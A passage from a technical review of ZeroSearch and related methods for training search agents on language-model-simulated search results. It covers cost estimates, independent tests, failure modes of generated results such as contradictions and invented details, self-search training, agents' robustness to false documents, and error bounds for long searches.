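The choice of training algorithm had a similar effect. With the 14-billion-parameter simulator and the rising schedule, REINFORCE gave 34.47, GRPO 33.17 and PPO 32.67. Comparing ZeroSearch trained with PPO to the Google run trained with REINFORCE would have shown a tie.

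### What the cost estimate covers

Sun and colleagues' estimate of $586.70 for 64,000 Google queries covers a 12-hour training run at the prices of SerpAPI, a company that sells access to Google results. A 14-billion-parameter simulator needs four A100 graphics processors for the same 12 hours, at a total of $70.80, or just under $1.50 per processor per hour. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported this as an 88% reduction:

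1 − 70.80 / 586.70 ≈ 0.88

The 7-billion-parameter simulator costs 94% less than Google search and the smallest one 97% less, although the agent trained with the smallest scored 2.3 points below the one trained on Google. The costs are for 12 hours of training Qwen-2.5-7B, while the scores come from separate runs with Qwen-2.5-3B.

The 88% saving applies only to the search results. Training the policy also takes graphics processors, whichever search engine it uses. Sun and colleagues ran the simulator on four processors and trained the policy on another four. If the second four cost as much as the first, simulating search lowers the total cost from about $658 to about $142, a saving of 78%.

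The estimate also leaves out the cost of building the simulator. A developer can avoid that cost by downloading the finished simulator, or can spread it over many training runs.

The price of real search matters more. At the 70 cents per thousand queries implied by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, 64,000 queries cost about $45. That is less than the cost of running the 14-billion-parameter simulator and only slightly more than the cost of running the 7-billion-parameter one. For a run of this size, most of the saving comes from comparing the simulator with an expensive search provider.

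More queries per attempt would favour the simulator on cost. The estimate allows only one, and two-hop questions usually need at least two. Doubling the number of queries would double the SerpAPI bill to about $1,170. The developer rents the simulator's processors by the hour, so its cost rises only if the run takes longer. Sun and colleagues note that their processors sit partly idle while the policy is updating, and suggest sharing one simulator among several training runs to use the idle time.

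The cost comparison has no entry for local retrieval, which has no fee per query either.

### An outside test with a very different result

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several released 7-billion-parameter agents as a baseline for their own. They ran every agent four times on 1,176 questions from ten sets, including the seven that Sun and colleagues used, and a language model judged whether each answer was correct.

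ZeroSearch came last, with an average of 18.8%. Search-R1 scored 50.9%, and the agents that other groups had trained on the live web scored between 56.6% and 66.8%. The standard errors, 0.2 points for ZeroSearch and 0.4 for Search-R1, reflect how much an agent's score varied between attempts at the same questions. They don't cover chance differences between training runs, but those couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 32 points.

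A problem with the set-up might explain ZeroSearch's low scores. The judge accepted correct answers in different words, and Wan and colleagues had removed badly written questions, so scores should have been higher than under exact match. Search-R1's were higher, but ZeroSearch's were lower than in Sun and colleagues' test, falling from 66.4 to 31.4 on TriviaQA and from 32.0 to 13.8 on HotpotQA. An untrained Qwen model of the same size scored 35.6 on TriviaQA from memory alone in Sun and colleagues' test. It seems unlikely that training with a simulator left the agent worse than that, since the same agent scored 53.9 on Bamboogle, well above the 33.3 that Sun and colleagues measured.

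One possible cause is that the agent had learned a different format from the one the test expected. Any run that ended without an answer scored zero, so a formatting problem could have lowered the score a lot. Prompts and search tools can also differ between laboratories, and small models are often sensitive to such differences.

Wan and colleagues conclude that live search during training substantially improves performance. Their comparison can't isolate that effect, because the agents also differ in training questions and training length. Their test also didn't repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment, because the Search-R1 agent they used had trained on the Wikipedia copy. The 18.8% is therefore a poor measure of what agents can learn from simulated search. Still, ZeroSearch's small lead over Search-R1 did not appear in this independent test, so the released agent may work well only under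 conditions close to those its developers used.

### What a test on Google can show

ZeroSearch agents got scores similar to Search-R1's when tested on Google, so they didn't learn to succeed only with the simulator, which would have been the worst outcome. They can't have relied entirely on results designed to contain the answer, because Google's results aren't designed that way.

However, a good score on Google doesn't require realistic training. In their follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B base with three retrieval programs that searched the 2018 Wikipedia copy, then tested the agents with Google. The programs were BM25, which matches the words in the query, and two versions of E5, which compares numerical representations of meaning. One version of E5 used an exact search and the other a faster approximate one.

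| Program used in training | Bamboogle, same program | Bamboogle, Google | SimpleQA, Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| E5, approximate | 40.0 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
| E5, exact | 42.4 | 56.0 | 60.3 |

Switching to Google raised the Bamboogle scores by 13 to 22 points. With Google, the agents trained on different search programs were at most 6.4 points apart, or 8 questions out of 125. A strong search engine at test time seems to make up for much of the weakness of the one used in training. Even an agent trained on keyword search over old Wikipedia articles did this well with Google, so ZeroSearch's similar success is little evidence of how closely its simulator resembles Google.

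Agents may not learn to search if the search results they get in training are too poor. When Jin and colleagues returned random passages for every query, the agent soon stopped searching and averaged 24.1% across the seven sets, against 43.0% for training and testing with exact E5. ZeroSearch's simulator was evidently useful enough to prevent this.

The published results also don't show the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between an agent's performance in the simulator and on real search. Measuring it would require testing the same agent on the same questions with each. Sun and colleagues report F1 rewards on training questions in the simulator and exact-match scores on test questions with Google, so the difference between them wouldn't measure this gap.

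The training curves for Qwen-2.5-3B have the same problem. ZeroSearch's reward starts below Search-R1's and later overtakes it, with less fluctuation, but the two agents trained with different search engines, and ZeroSearch's simulator was given the answers. ZeroSearch's lower initial reward is also surprising, because the schedule for this model begins with no noisy documents, when the simulator should be most helpful.

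Sun and colleagues counted the turns that the LLaMA-3.2-3B base agent took per question during training in the simulator. The count fell sharply at first, as the agent stopped making redundant calls, then rose along with the reward and levelled off. They interpret the rise as the agent learning to retrieve relevant documents. Because the counts come from the simulator, they don't show how the finished agent searches Google.

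Final accuracy also doesn't distinguish answers an agent found by searching from answers it remembered. In one of Sun and colleagues' sample rollouts, the agent was asked to name the spouse of the actor who played the sergeant major in *We Were Soldiers*. It searched for the actor, found Sam Elliott, then searched for his spouse and answered Katharine Ross. A model that remembered the couple would have earned the same score. Memory matters a lot on some question sets. On TriviaQA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without search scored 47.4, while the ZeroSearch version scored 66.4. An agent could therefore have learned some poor search habits from the simulator and still done well, as long as it knew the answer or a later query found it.

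## Where generated results differ from retrieved ones

Fine-tuning narrows the difference in style that Sun and colleagues emphasise, but a fine-tuned simulator still has no web pages to draw on. This affects which facts the agent reads and how much it gains from a well-chosen query.

### No collection behind the results

A retrieval program picks from documents that existed before the query:

results = R(query, collection)

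As long as the program and the collection stay the same, every search in a rollout draws on the same set of facts. ZeroSearch's simulator makes a random draw instead:

results ~ π<sub>ψ</sub>( · | query, question, answer, label )

The simulator's prompt template includes a label, "useful" or "noisy", but has no place for earlier results, so the simulator writes the results for each search without access to previous ones. An agent that searches for a singer's birthplace and then for her biography can get two different towns. If a simulator gives the right town 70% of the time and its errors are independent, one page will be right and the other wrong 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

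Generated results can contradict each other simply because the language model samples them at random, which leaves the agent no underlying reason to discover. Real pages also contradict each other, but usually for a reason the agent can find, such as one page being out of date or two people sharing a name.

A simulator can avoid some contradictions if its prompt includes the earlier searches. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator from Alibaba. It is a *language world model*, a language model trained to predict how an environment responds to an agent's action, and its input includes all the earlier actions and responses. The model still has to use that history correctly, which gets harder as a search grows longer.

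### Missing knowledge and invented detail

A simulator can draw only on its training data and its prompt, so it lacks information about events after its training data was collected and is unreliable on obscure ones. When no document matches a query well, a search engine returns poor matches, but a simulator told to write five useful documents will still write five and can make up plausible details to do so.

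Sun and colleagues' example of a "useful" simulated document about the 2018 Tour de France names the right runner-up but puts Geraint Thomas, who won, third. The runner-up was probably the stored answer, which the prompt supplies, while the simulator had to fill in the rest of the podium itself. Under ZeroSearch's labelling rule, the document is useful because it is sufficient to answer the question, and an agent that reads it and names the runner-up earns the full reward.

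The false detail could still affect the agent. Masking keeps the simulator's words out of the update, but agents often restate what they have read before they answer, and the update includes those restatements. If an agent writes that Thomas finished third and then gives the right runner-up, the update makes both statements more likely. The effect of any one error is probably small, but Zuo and colleagues warn that simulating a real search engine can teach an agent plausible falsehoods. They later avoid the problem by having the simulator invent a fictional world.

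Giving the simulator more evidence doesn't remove these errors. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tests finished search agents on generated documents whose quality is controlled. The generator, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, writes one paragraph per search. When the paragraph is supposed to be accurate, the prompt includes supporting evidence from the question set, such as the relevant Wikipedia passages.

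Three annotators checked a random sample of 50 documents against that evidence, with at least two annotators per document. The table shows their 100 judgments on factual accuracy.

| Intended content | Judged accurate | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 56 | 13 |
| Inaccurate | 1 | 30 |

Annotators found an error in about 19% of their judgments on supposedly accurate documents. Some of these may reflect strict reading, since they had to decide whether every claim was right, and they agreed only 81% of the time. But ZeroSearch's largest simulator has less than half as many parameters and receives only the final answer, without supporting passages, so its error rate is probably higher.

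The annotators checked accuracy and whether the sources looked as trustworthy or untrustworthy as intended, but they didn't compare the documents with what a real search engine returns for the same queries. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that generated documents may be cleaner and less varied than real web content.

### No page behind the snippet

ZeroSearch's simulator writes snippets of about 30 words that don't link to full pages. An agent trained on them never practises choosing which results to open or finding the one relevant paragraph in a long page. These tasks are a large part of what current agents do. The agent in *LiteResearcher*, for example, made more page visits than searches.

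A simulator can also write the web pages themselves. The search tasks in *Qwen-AgentWorld* include a tool for extracting the text of a web page, and the model predicts that tool's output as well. The generated page can therefore also contradict the snippet that led to it.

The simulator can also make up web addresses. Zuo and colleagues show simulated results for a query about *Big Eyes*, Tim Burton's 2014 film, at two stages of the simulator's training. The earlier results include an address on the film database IMDb with a made-up identification number in the right format. In the later results, the number is different, the snippets are closer to the real ones, and Wikipedia comes first, as it often does in real results. The later results look more realistic, but a realistic-looking address doesn't help an agent check a claim at its source.

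### Quality set by an instruction

With a real search engine, the quality of the results depends heavily on the query. In ZeroSearch, the chance that the simulating model receives the "useful" prompt depends only on how far training has progressed. At the end of the 7-billion-parameter run, a precise query and a careless one each have a 25% chance of being answered under the "useful" prompt.

The query still matters, because it determines what the results are about. But a careless query can get a good answer when the label is "useful", since the answer is in the prompt, and a precise one can get nothing when the label is "noisy". Let *p* be the probability of the noisy label, and let U and N be the amounts by which a better query raises the chance of success under the useful and noisy labels. The average benefit of a better query is

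(1 − *p*) × U + *p* × N

If noisy results never contain the answer, N is close to zero. The benefit then shrinks as *p* rises, and at *p* = 0.75 it is a quarter of what it was at the start. In practice, noisy results sometimes contain a helpful fragment, so the loss is probably smaller. But the schedule still weakens the reward for searching well as it makes training harder.

### How well models predict real search results

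Zuo and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real responses with AgentWorldBench, a test published in June 2026. They recorded agents working in real environments, then had language models predict what the environment returned at selected steps. The test has 2,170 of these steps from seven domains, and about a fifth of the steps come from search. The other domains are calls to software tools, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop computers.

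Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the real response and rated it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- **Format:** whether the response has the right structure.
- **Factuality:** whether its facts are correct.
- **Consistency:** whether it agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- **Realism:** whether it resembles the real environment's behaviour.
- **Quality:** whether it is complete without being too long.

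The score is the average of the five ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The judge doesn't require an exact match on details that no simulator could reproduce, such as a timestamp. But for search, a prediction that contradicts the reference answer gets zero for factuality, even if it looks plausible.

| Model | Search | Average of all seven domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 37.82 | 58.71 |
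| GPT-5.4 | 37.26 | 58.25 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion | 36.69 | 56.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.14 | 56.59 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, no world-model training | 30.81 | 54.74 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, no world-model training | 25.98 | 47.73 |

Search was the hardest domain for every model. The best search score was 37.82, compared with 54.66 for web browsing, the next hardest, and about 70 for tool calls and desktop computers. Stronger models released since then may do better.

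The absolute scores depend on the judge. Zuo and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges, and GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three. But all three ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave factuality the lowest ratings overall. Factuality improved by 11.3% during the 35-billion-parameter model's training, the largest relative gain, but was still the lowest at the end.

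A model can learn the format of a response from examples and check its consistency with earlier turns. In some domains it can also work out the facts. In one terminal task, the model predicted a file's size, exactly 53 bytes, by counting its characters, including line breaks. A model can't calculate the contents of a web page this way, so it has to remember them, and the page may have changed since the model was trained.

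An experiment by Zuo and colleagues suggests that a model can get much better at simulating search without learning more about the web. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on terminal tasks alone, and its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Terminal output contains few of the facts that a search engine would return, so most of the gain probably came from using the context better and learning what a response should look like. This partly supports Sun and colleagues' emphasis on style, since training can supply much of what a simulator initially lacks. After that, the simulator's knowledge seems to be the main limit.

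A real search engine wouldn't score 100 either. *DR Tulu* reports that the same query sent to Google twice can return noticeably different results, and a judge would mark the second set down for differing from the first. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from variation in search results, but that variation can't explain contradictions of the reference answer, which two sets of real results would rarely produce.

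### When the agent writes its own results

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, go further than ZeroSearch by removing the separate simulator. SSRL stands for self-search reinforcement learning. The policy writes a query, writes the search results itself, and then continues to reason from them, all in one uninterrupted piece of text. Its objective is

maximise E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · D<sub>KL</sub>[ π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) ]

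This is ZeroSearch's objective without the simulator, π<sub>ψ</sub>. The policy, π<sub>θ</sub>, generates the whole rollout *y*, including the documents. The reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

In SSRL, unlike in ZeroSearch, the policy writes the documents itself, so an exact update would include them. Fan and colleagues masked them anyway and found that this improved performance. They suggest that masking encourages the model to reason in more detail.

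**Repeated sampling.** Before any training, Fan and colleagues measured how much knowledge they could get out of a model by asking the same question many times. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *K* recorded attempts at a question were correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*K* − *c*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two correct attempts out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The reported score is the average over all questions.

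With 1,024 attempts per question, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 87.2% on Bamboogle, about two and a half times its score with one attempt. On TriviaQA it reached 81.2%, close to the 81.4% scored by a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have great potential to simulate the web.

Pass@k counts a question as solved even if the model almost never produces the right answer. An answer that comes up once in 500 attempts has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024. Choosing the most common answer brought only marginal gains as the number of attempts grew, so the model often repeats a wrong answer more than the right one. An agent using a simulator gets one sample per search and can't tell whether it is correct, so the single-attempt score, about 35% on Bamboogle, is a better guide to how reliable the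 results would be.

**Scores without search.** Fan and colleagues then used SSRL to train Llama models on the same two question sets as ZeroSearch, and compared them with ZeroSearch and Search-R1 agents. During testing, the SSRL models still wrote their own search results, while the other agents used Google. The table gives the better of the base and instruct versions for each method.

| Model and method | Average, six question sets | Average without Bamboogle |
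|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: SSRL | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: ZeroSearch | 34.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: Search-R1 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion: SSRL | 43.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion: ZeroSearch | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion: Search-R1 | 40.4 | 41.3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that SSRL outperforms methods that use a search engine, but its whole lead comes from the Bamboogle benchmark. Without Bamboogle, SSRL comes last with both models. The Bamboogle comparison also looks unfair, because the SSRL scores in the table are consistent with the full set of 125 questions, while the ZeroSearch and Search-R1 scores are consistent with the 72-question version that Sun and colleagues seem to have used.

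A model with no access to documents scores within about three points of agents that can search Google. This small gap probably reflects the tests more than the method, since a model can answer many of the questions from memory.

Fan and colleagues also replaced the self-written results with real ones, from Google or a local collection, for up to three searches per question. Three of the four models improved. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gained the most, rising from 30.2 to 47.9, and the smaller Llama rose from 35.2 to 41.9. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had scored highest with self-written results, fell from 43.1 to 35.5. Its score on Natural Questions dropped from 48.0 to 33.2, so it must have lost answers that it could previously give from memory. Fan and colleagues suggest that the real results differed too much from those the model had learned to write.

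A similar problem appeared in a variant of the training that had no stored answers and rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. The smaller Llama then scored 56.1 with its own results and 54.5 with real ones. These models answered almost every question after a single query, and tended to choose a candidate answer first and then search for confirmation. Results that a model writes itself come from the same weights as its guess, so they are likely to confirm it. A real search engine is much more likely to expose a wrong guess, but this helps only if the agent then revises its answer.

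In another experiment, an untrained copy of the policy wrote the search results and stayed fixed while the policy trained. Training collapsed after about 100 steps. The smaller Llama ended at 21.9, compared with 20.7 for the untrained model reasoning step by step. The larger one ended at 22.4, below its untrained score of 25.0.

ZeroSearch's simulator is also frozen, yet its agents learn. This may be because the simulator's prompt contains the correct answer. That explanation is more likely than fine-tuning, which can't be the whole reason because Sun and colleagues got useful training even from a 3-billion-parameter simulator that was prompted but not fine-tuned. If the answer in the prompt is the reason, much of the useful information in the simulated results comes from the training set's stored answers, and less from the simulator's own knowledge.

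### How result quality changes the agent's searching

In Jin and colleagues' follow-up to Search-R1, the strength of the search engine used in training also affected how often each agent searched. In the table, recall measures how often the search returned the information needed, and each agent was tested with the same engine it had trained with.

| Engine in training | Average recall | Average exact match | Searching during training |
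|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 24.1% | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | Gradually increased |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | Moderate |

The agents learned to search as often as was useful with their search engine. BM25 often missed relevant results on the first attempt, and Jin and colleagues attribute the rising number of searches to the agent refining its queries to compensate. Agents using E5 found relevant information in fewer searches.

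The search habits an agent learns from a simulator depend on how helpful the simulator is. A "useful" prompt that contains the answer can produce better results than even exact E5, whose recall was only 30.4%, and an agent trained on such results may learn to stop searching too early for the real web. Noisy results would push the agent to search more, but not necessarily to write better queries. The BM25 agent had a reason to improve its wording because better queries found better passages. In ZeroSearch, repeating a query after a noisy result gives the agent the same chance of a "useful" prompt as rewriting it. The simulator can therefore teach persistence more easily than good wording.

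### Whether plausible results are enough

A simulator's accuracy may not matter much if the aim is to teach an agent how to use a tool. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, argue that the simulator's responses need only be reasonable and consistent. In their example, an agent asks a simulated weather service for the weather in Seattle. It matters little whether the reply matches the real weather that day, because the agent is learning to choose the right tool, supply the right city and date, read the reply and report it correctly.

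Tang and colleagues' system, TRUSTEE, uses one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to invent the tasks, play the user, write the tools' responses and judge the outcome. After another copy of Qwen3-8B trained in this environment, its score on the multi-turn part of a standard tool-use test rose from 39.9 to 46.4. A stronger model rated the simulated tool responses 3.77 out of 5, the lowest score among the six aspects it assessed. The agent improved despite these imperfect responses, which is good evidence for Tang and colleagues' view of tool use in general. They also cite ZeroSearch in support of that view.

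Their argument applies to the parts of searching that resemble calling a weather service. An agent trained on invented results can learn to write a query in the right format, break a question into steps and keep searching until it has an answer. ZeroSearch's results fit this, because its agents still worked when they searched with Google.

The weather example works because the agent only has to pass the information on, whereas a search agent has to decide whether to believe it. The rewards also differ. TRUSTEE's judge evaluates how the agent handled the task and has no real forecast to compare with the reply, so an invented temperature doesn't lower the agent's reward. ZeroSearch compares the agent's answer with a fact about the real world, so a false result along the way can make the agent lose the reward.

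Suppose the question is where the winner of the 2018 Tour de France was born. The stored answer is Cardiff, so the simulator's prompt contains Cardiff but not Geraint Thomas's name. If the first set of results names another rider as the winner, an agent that follows the evidence will look up the wrong person, while an agent that ignores the results and answers from memory that Thomas won will earn the reward. The simulator might also use the answer in its prompt and write that the other rider was born in Cardiff, in which case the agent would be rewarded for following false results. Neither outcome trains the agent to weigh evidence. A simulator that contradicts itself from one search to the next also fails Tang and colleagues' requirement of consistency.

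DeepStress shows how much agents differ in this kind of judgment. Rousseau and colleagues tested twelve systems on questions from HotpotQA and from BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder set requiring long searches. They varied how relevant, accurate and trustworthy the documents appeared, one property at a time. The results show that agents can search competently and still believe documents too readily, but they don't show what training on a simulator does to judgment, because ZeroSearch was not among the systems tested.

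False documents misled agents more often than irrelevant ones. The DR Tulu agent gave a confident wrong answer 33.8% of the time when every document was irrelevant and 59.1% of the time when every document was on topic but false. A smaller agent, SpiqaDR, declined to answer 38.0% of the time with irrelevant documents but only 15.2% of the time with false ones. The falsehoods were obvious, as in one generated document that describes Debussy as a seventeenth-century Baroque composer.

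Search-R1 did not appear to take the reliability of its sources into account. It answered between 78% and 80% of questions correctly whether the accurate information appeared on a reputable site or in sensational prose on a site known for fake news. It had trained on Wikipedia passages, which offered little opportunity to learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. ZeroSearch's labels wouldn't teach this either, since they depend on whether a document answers the query and not on whether its source is reliable.

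The usual tests can miss this weakness because models can answer many of the questions from memory. When every document was false, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, close to the 65.5% it scored with no search. On BrowseComp-Plus, where memory is little help, scores with false documents fell almost to zero. ZeroSearch uses HotpotQA for both training and testing, so an agent could do well in both without learning to judge what it reads.

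Rousseau and colleagues also mixed true and false documents in equal parts. The true ones all drew on the same evidence, while the generator wrote each false one separately, so an agent could find the truth by searching several times and keeping the claim that recurred. The same strategy would often work in ZeroSearch, because every prompt to the simulator contains the correct answer, while the details it makes up vary from sample to sample. The strategy is riskier on the real web because websites copy each other's mistakes.

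## Why long searches are harder to simulate

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that ZeroSearch is "often insufficient for training models on complex, long-horizon reasoning tasks". They made this claim in one sentence and did not test it directly, but there are good reasons to think it is right.

They compared their agents with ZeroSearch's only on the seven usual question sets, whose questions take few searches. They also ran two harder tests, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, a set of questions that often require several steps of web research. The caption for those results lists ZeroSearch among the methods compared, but the table has no scores for it.

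The comparison on short questions is also unreliable. For the instruct version of LLaMA-3.2-3B, all seven ZeroSearch scores that Zhang and colleagues report are identical to the exact-match scores that Sun and colleagues published, but a judge model scored Zhang and colleagues' own agents. The ZeroSearch score on Bamboogle therefore fits the 72-question version, although Zhang and colleagues say they used the full set.

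If ZeroSearch agents do struggle with long searches, the cause could be training questions that need few searches, search results with no pages to open, or simulated results that contradict each other over many turns. The training questions would also limit an agent trained with a real search engine.

### Short training questions

Sun and colleagues base their cost estimate on about 64,000 searches for 64,000 rollouts, which suggests that their agents searched roughly once per rollout. They don't report a count per rollout, though, and may have assumed one search each, since the two figures match so closely. Both of the complete rollouts they print contain two searches.

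Most of the training questions have one or two hops, so the training set also gave an efficient agent little reason to search more than two or three times. The *LiteResearcher* agent, by contrast, made 35 searches and 47 page visits to answer one question. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in the rollouts, so an agent that finishes after two searches gets no practice at dropping a candidate after ten failed queries or returning to a clue it had set aside.

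Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of question length in their own environment. Without the second stage of training, which adds questions of up to 12 hops, their agent solved 29 of GAIA's 103 questions instead of 44. They also fixed that stage at 400 steps and varied the maximum number of hops. Raising the maximum from 6 to 9 improved results on the hard tests only a little, but raising it to 12 improved them a lot.

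A developer could give ZeroSearch's simulator longer questions too, but two parts of its design would then work less well. One is the stored answer in the prompt, which covers only the last fact the agent needs. Suppose the simulator gets each of the other facts right 90% of the time, and that one wrong fact makes the search fail. The whole chain would then be right for 90% of two-hop questions, 59% of six-hop questions and 31% of twelve-hop questions.

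The noise schedule also makes long searches harder to simulate. By the end of the 7-billion-parameter run, only one search in four gets the "useful" prompt. If only those searches move the agent forward, each hop takes four searches on average, and a twelve-hop question takes 48. A noise level that makes a short question moderately hard could make a long one almost impossible, so long questions would need a gentler schedule.

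### Snippets without pages

ZeroSearch does not provide full pages, which matters more in a long search because the agent usually has to read several sources and check them against each other. A snippet is often enough to answer a question like who came second in a race.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly measures how much agents lose when they can't choose what to read. Their agents normally see snippets and decide which documents to open. In a simpler version, every search returned the full documents, so the agents read them without choosing among them. The number of GAIA questions solved fell from 44 to 37, and the average score fell by 7.7 points on multi-hop questions and 2 points on single-hop ones. The drop on GAIA could be partly luck, but the pattern suggests that choosing what to read matters more when questions take more steps to answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't test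 an agent that sees only snippets.

The simulator could also write full pages, but long output introduces other errors. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) trained several language models to simulate software tools, websites and other environments. The models had trouble with numbered results that continue over several pages. One such error, repeated pagination, occurred in 3.8% of turns with one simulator and 1.1% with another. When a tool had to return the whole contents of a database, some models repeated themselves and others made up the contents.

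### Agreeing with every earlier response

Because ZeroSearch's simulator can't see its earlier responses, the risk of contradictions grows with the length of the search. With *T* responses, the number of pairs that could conflict is

*T*(*T* − 1) / 2

Two searches make one pair, five make 10 and 35 make 595. Most pairs will be about different things, so they can't conflict, but the opportunities for conflict still grow much faster than the number of searches.

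A query to a simulator can add to the world that the agent is investigating, whereas a query to a real search engine leaves the web unchanged. When the simulator invents a detail, its later responses must be consistent with it. If the third response says a novelist has a sister in Leeds, the thirtieth must not describe the novelist as an only child, and the only record of the sister is the text of the third response.

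*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *state drift* for the silent loss of earlier changes when a simulator has no lasting memory. Its test was designed to isolate errors made in a single step, so it doesn't measure this loss. In each of 400 cases, the model received the complete state of a software environment, a call to one of its tools and the tool's code. It had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state.

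Seven leading models predicted the state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when nothing was supposed to change, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something was. The scoring was strict, since one wrong field made the whole state wrong, and some fields, such as times taken from a clock, were unpredictable. But these models were given the full state and the rules, and the task is harder for a simulator that must first reconstruct the state from a long history.

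The errors often didn't show in the replies. When a case involved three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. For example, a simulator can correctly report that a sale of shares went through but fail to reduce the number of shares held. The agent sees only the reply, so it can't notice the problem until a later step depends on the missing change.

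Searching doesn't change any data, so the results for software tools don't carry over directly. But a simulated search engine still has to keep track of the facts in its earlier responses, because a new response that looks fine on its own can contradict them.

### How small errors add up

A standard argument from probability limits how far an agent's average reward in a simulator can be from its average reward in the real environment. Suppose a search lasts *T* turns and ends with a reward between 0 and 1. At each turn, given the same history and query, the simulator and the real search engine each have a probability distribution over possible responses. Let ε be the most that these distributions can differ, measured as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Then, for a fixed agent,

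| E<sub>simulated</sub>[*r*] − E<sub>real</sub>[*r*] | ≤ *T*ε

We can see why by replacing the real search engine's responses with the simulator's one turn at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement changes the distribution of one response by at most ε. Whatever that response is, the expected reward from there on lies between 0 and 1, so the replacement changes the expected reward by at most ε. After all *T* responses have been replaced, the total change is at most *T*ε.

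A slightly tighter limit comes from asking how often a whole simulated search could match a real one. Each response can match with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so all *T* can match with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>, and the rewards can differ only in the remaining cases. With ε = 0.02, the two limits are:

| Turns | *T*ε | 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
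| 50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

If an agent averages a reward of 0.60 in the simulator over five turns, it must average between 0.50 and 0.70 on real search. Over 50 turns, the simple limit rises to 1, which guarantees nothing because two rewards between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that. The tighter limit guarantees very little. To restore the 0.10 limit at 50 turns, the developer would have to cut ε from 0.02 to 0.002.

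These are worst cases, and the actual difference may be much smaller. Errors can cancel out, and an agent that reads a bad page can search again. But the limit assumes that ε stays the same throughout the search. If the simulator gets worse as the search goes on, the limit becomes the sum of the errors at each turn, ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> + … + ε<sub>*T*</sub>, which grows faster than the number of turns. It also applies only to a fixed agent, whereas training keeps changing the agent and may steer it towards the simulator's errors.

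### Measuring the content that matters

ε is more useful if it counts two responses as equal when they would lead the agent to behave the same way. If it measured differences in exact wording, it would be close to 1 for almost any search, because two accurate summaries of the same page rarely use the same words. The limit would then be useless even for a single turn. The argument still holds with the looser comparison, provided the agent ignores the remaining differences.

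Scoring the overlap in wording doesn't solve the problem, because a copy that omits the answer can score higher than one that keeps it. For example, a 150-word page of results might mention Tom Dumoulin, the runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France, once. If his name is the answer and a simulated copy omits only that, the F1 formula from ZeroSearch's reward gives the copy 2 × 148 / (148 + 150), or 0.99. A copy that keeps the name but omits two irrelevant 30-word snippets gets only 0.75.

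*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) reports an experiment in which word overlap gave the more harmful deletion a higher score. Deleting irrelevant material from an environment's responses resulted in a score of 0.803, while deleting the one item that the agent needed for its next action resulted in a score of 0.961.

In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe a training method called BehR that scores the effect on behaviour instead. It uses a fixed reference agent and the action that an agent actually took next in a recorded session. The score depends on how much the probability of that action changes when the simulated response replaces the real one:

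gap = | log P(action | real response) − log P(action | simulated response) |

If the probability is 0.80 with the real response and 0.78 with the simulated one, the gap is about 0.03. If the simulated response lacks the decisive item and the probability drops to 0.10, the gap is about 2.1. According to the survey, training a simulator to reduce this gap made whole tasks considerably more consistent with the real environment without making single predictions less accurate. The measure depends on the reference agent, which may overlook a detail that another agent would use.

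### Whole tasks in a simulator

Two of the survey's lead authors had already measured how well simulators hold up over whole tasks. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate several text environments, mostly on recordings of GPT-4o at work. They then had agents attempt tasks inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their main measure is

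consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment directly

A ratio of 100% means that working in the simulator did not lower the agent's overall performance. The table gives the results for a simulator based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaged over seven agents.

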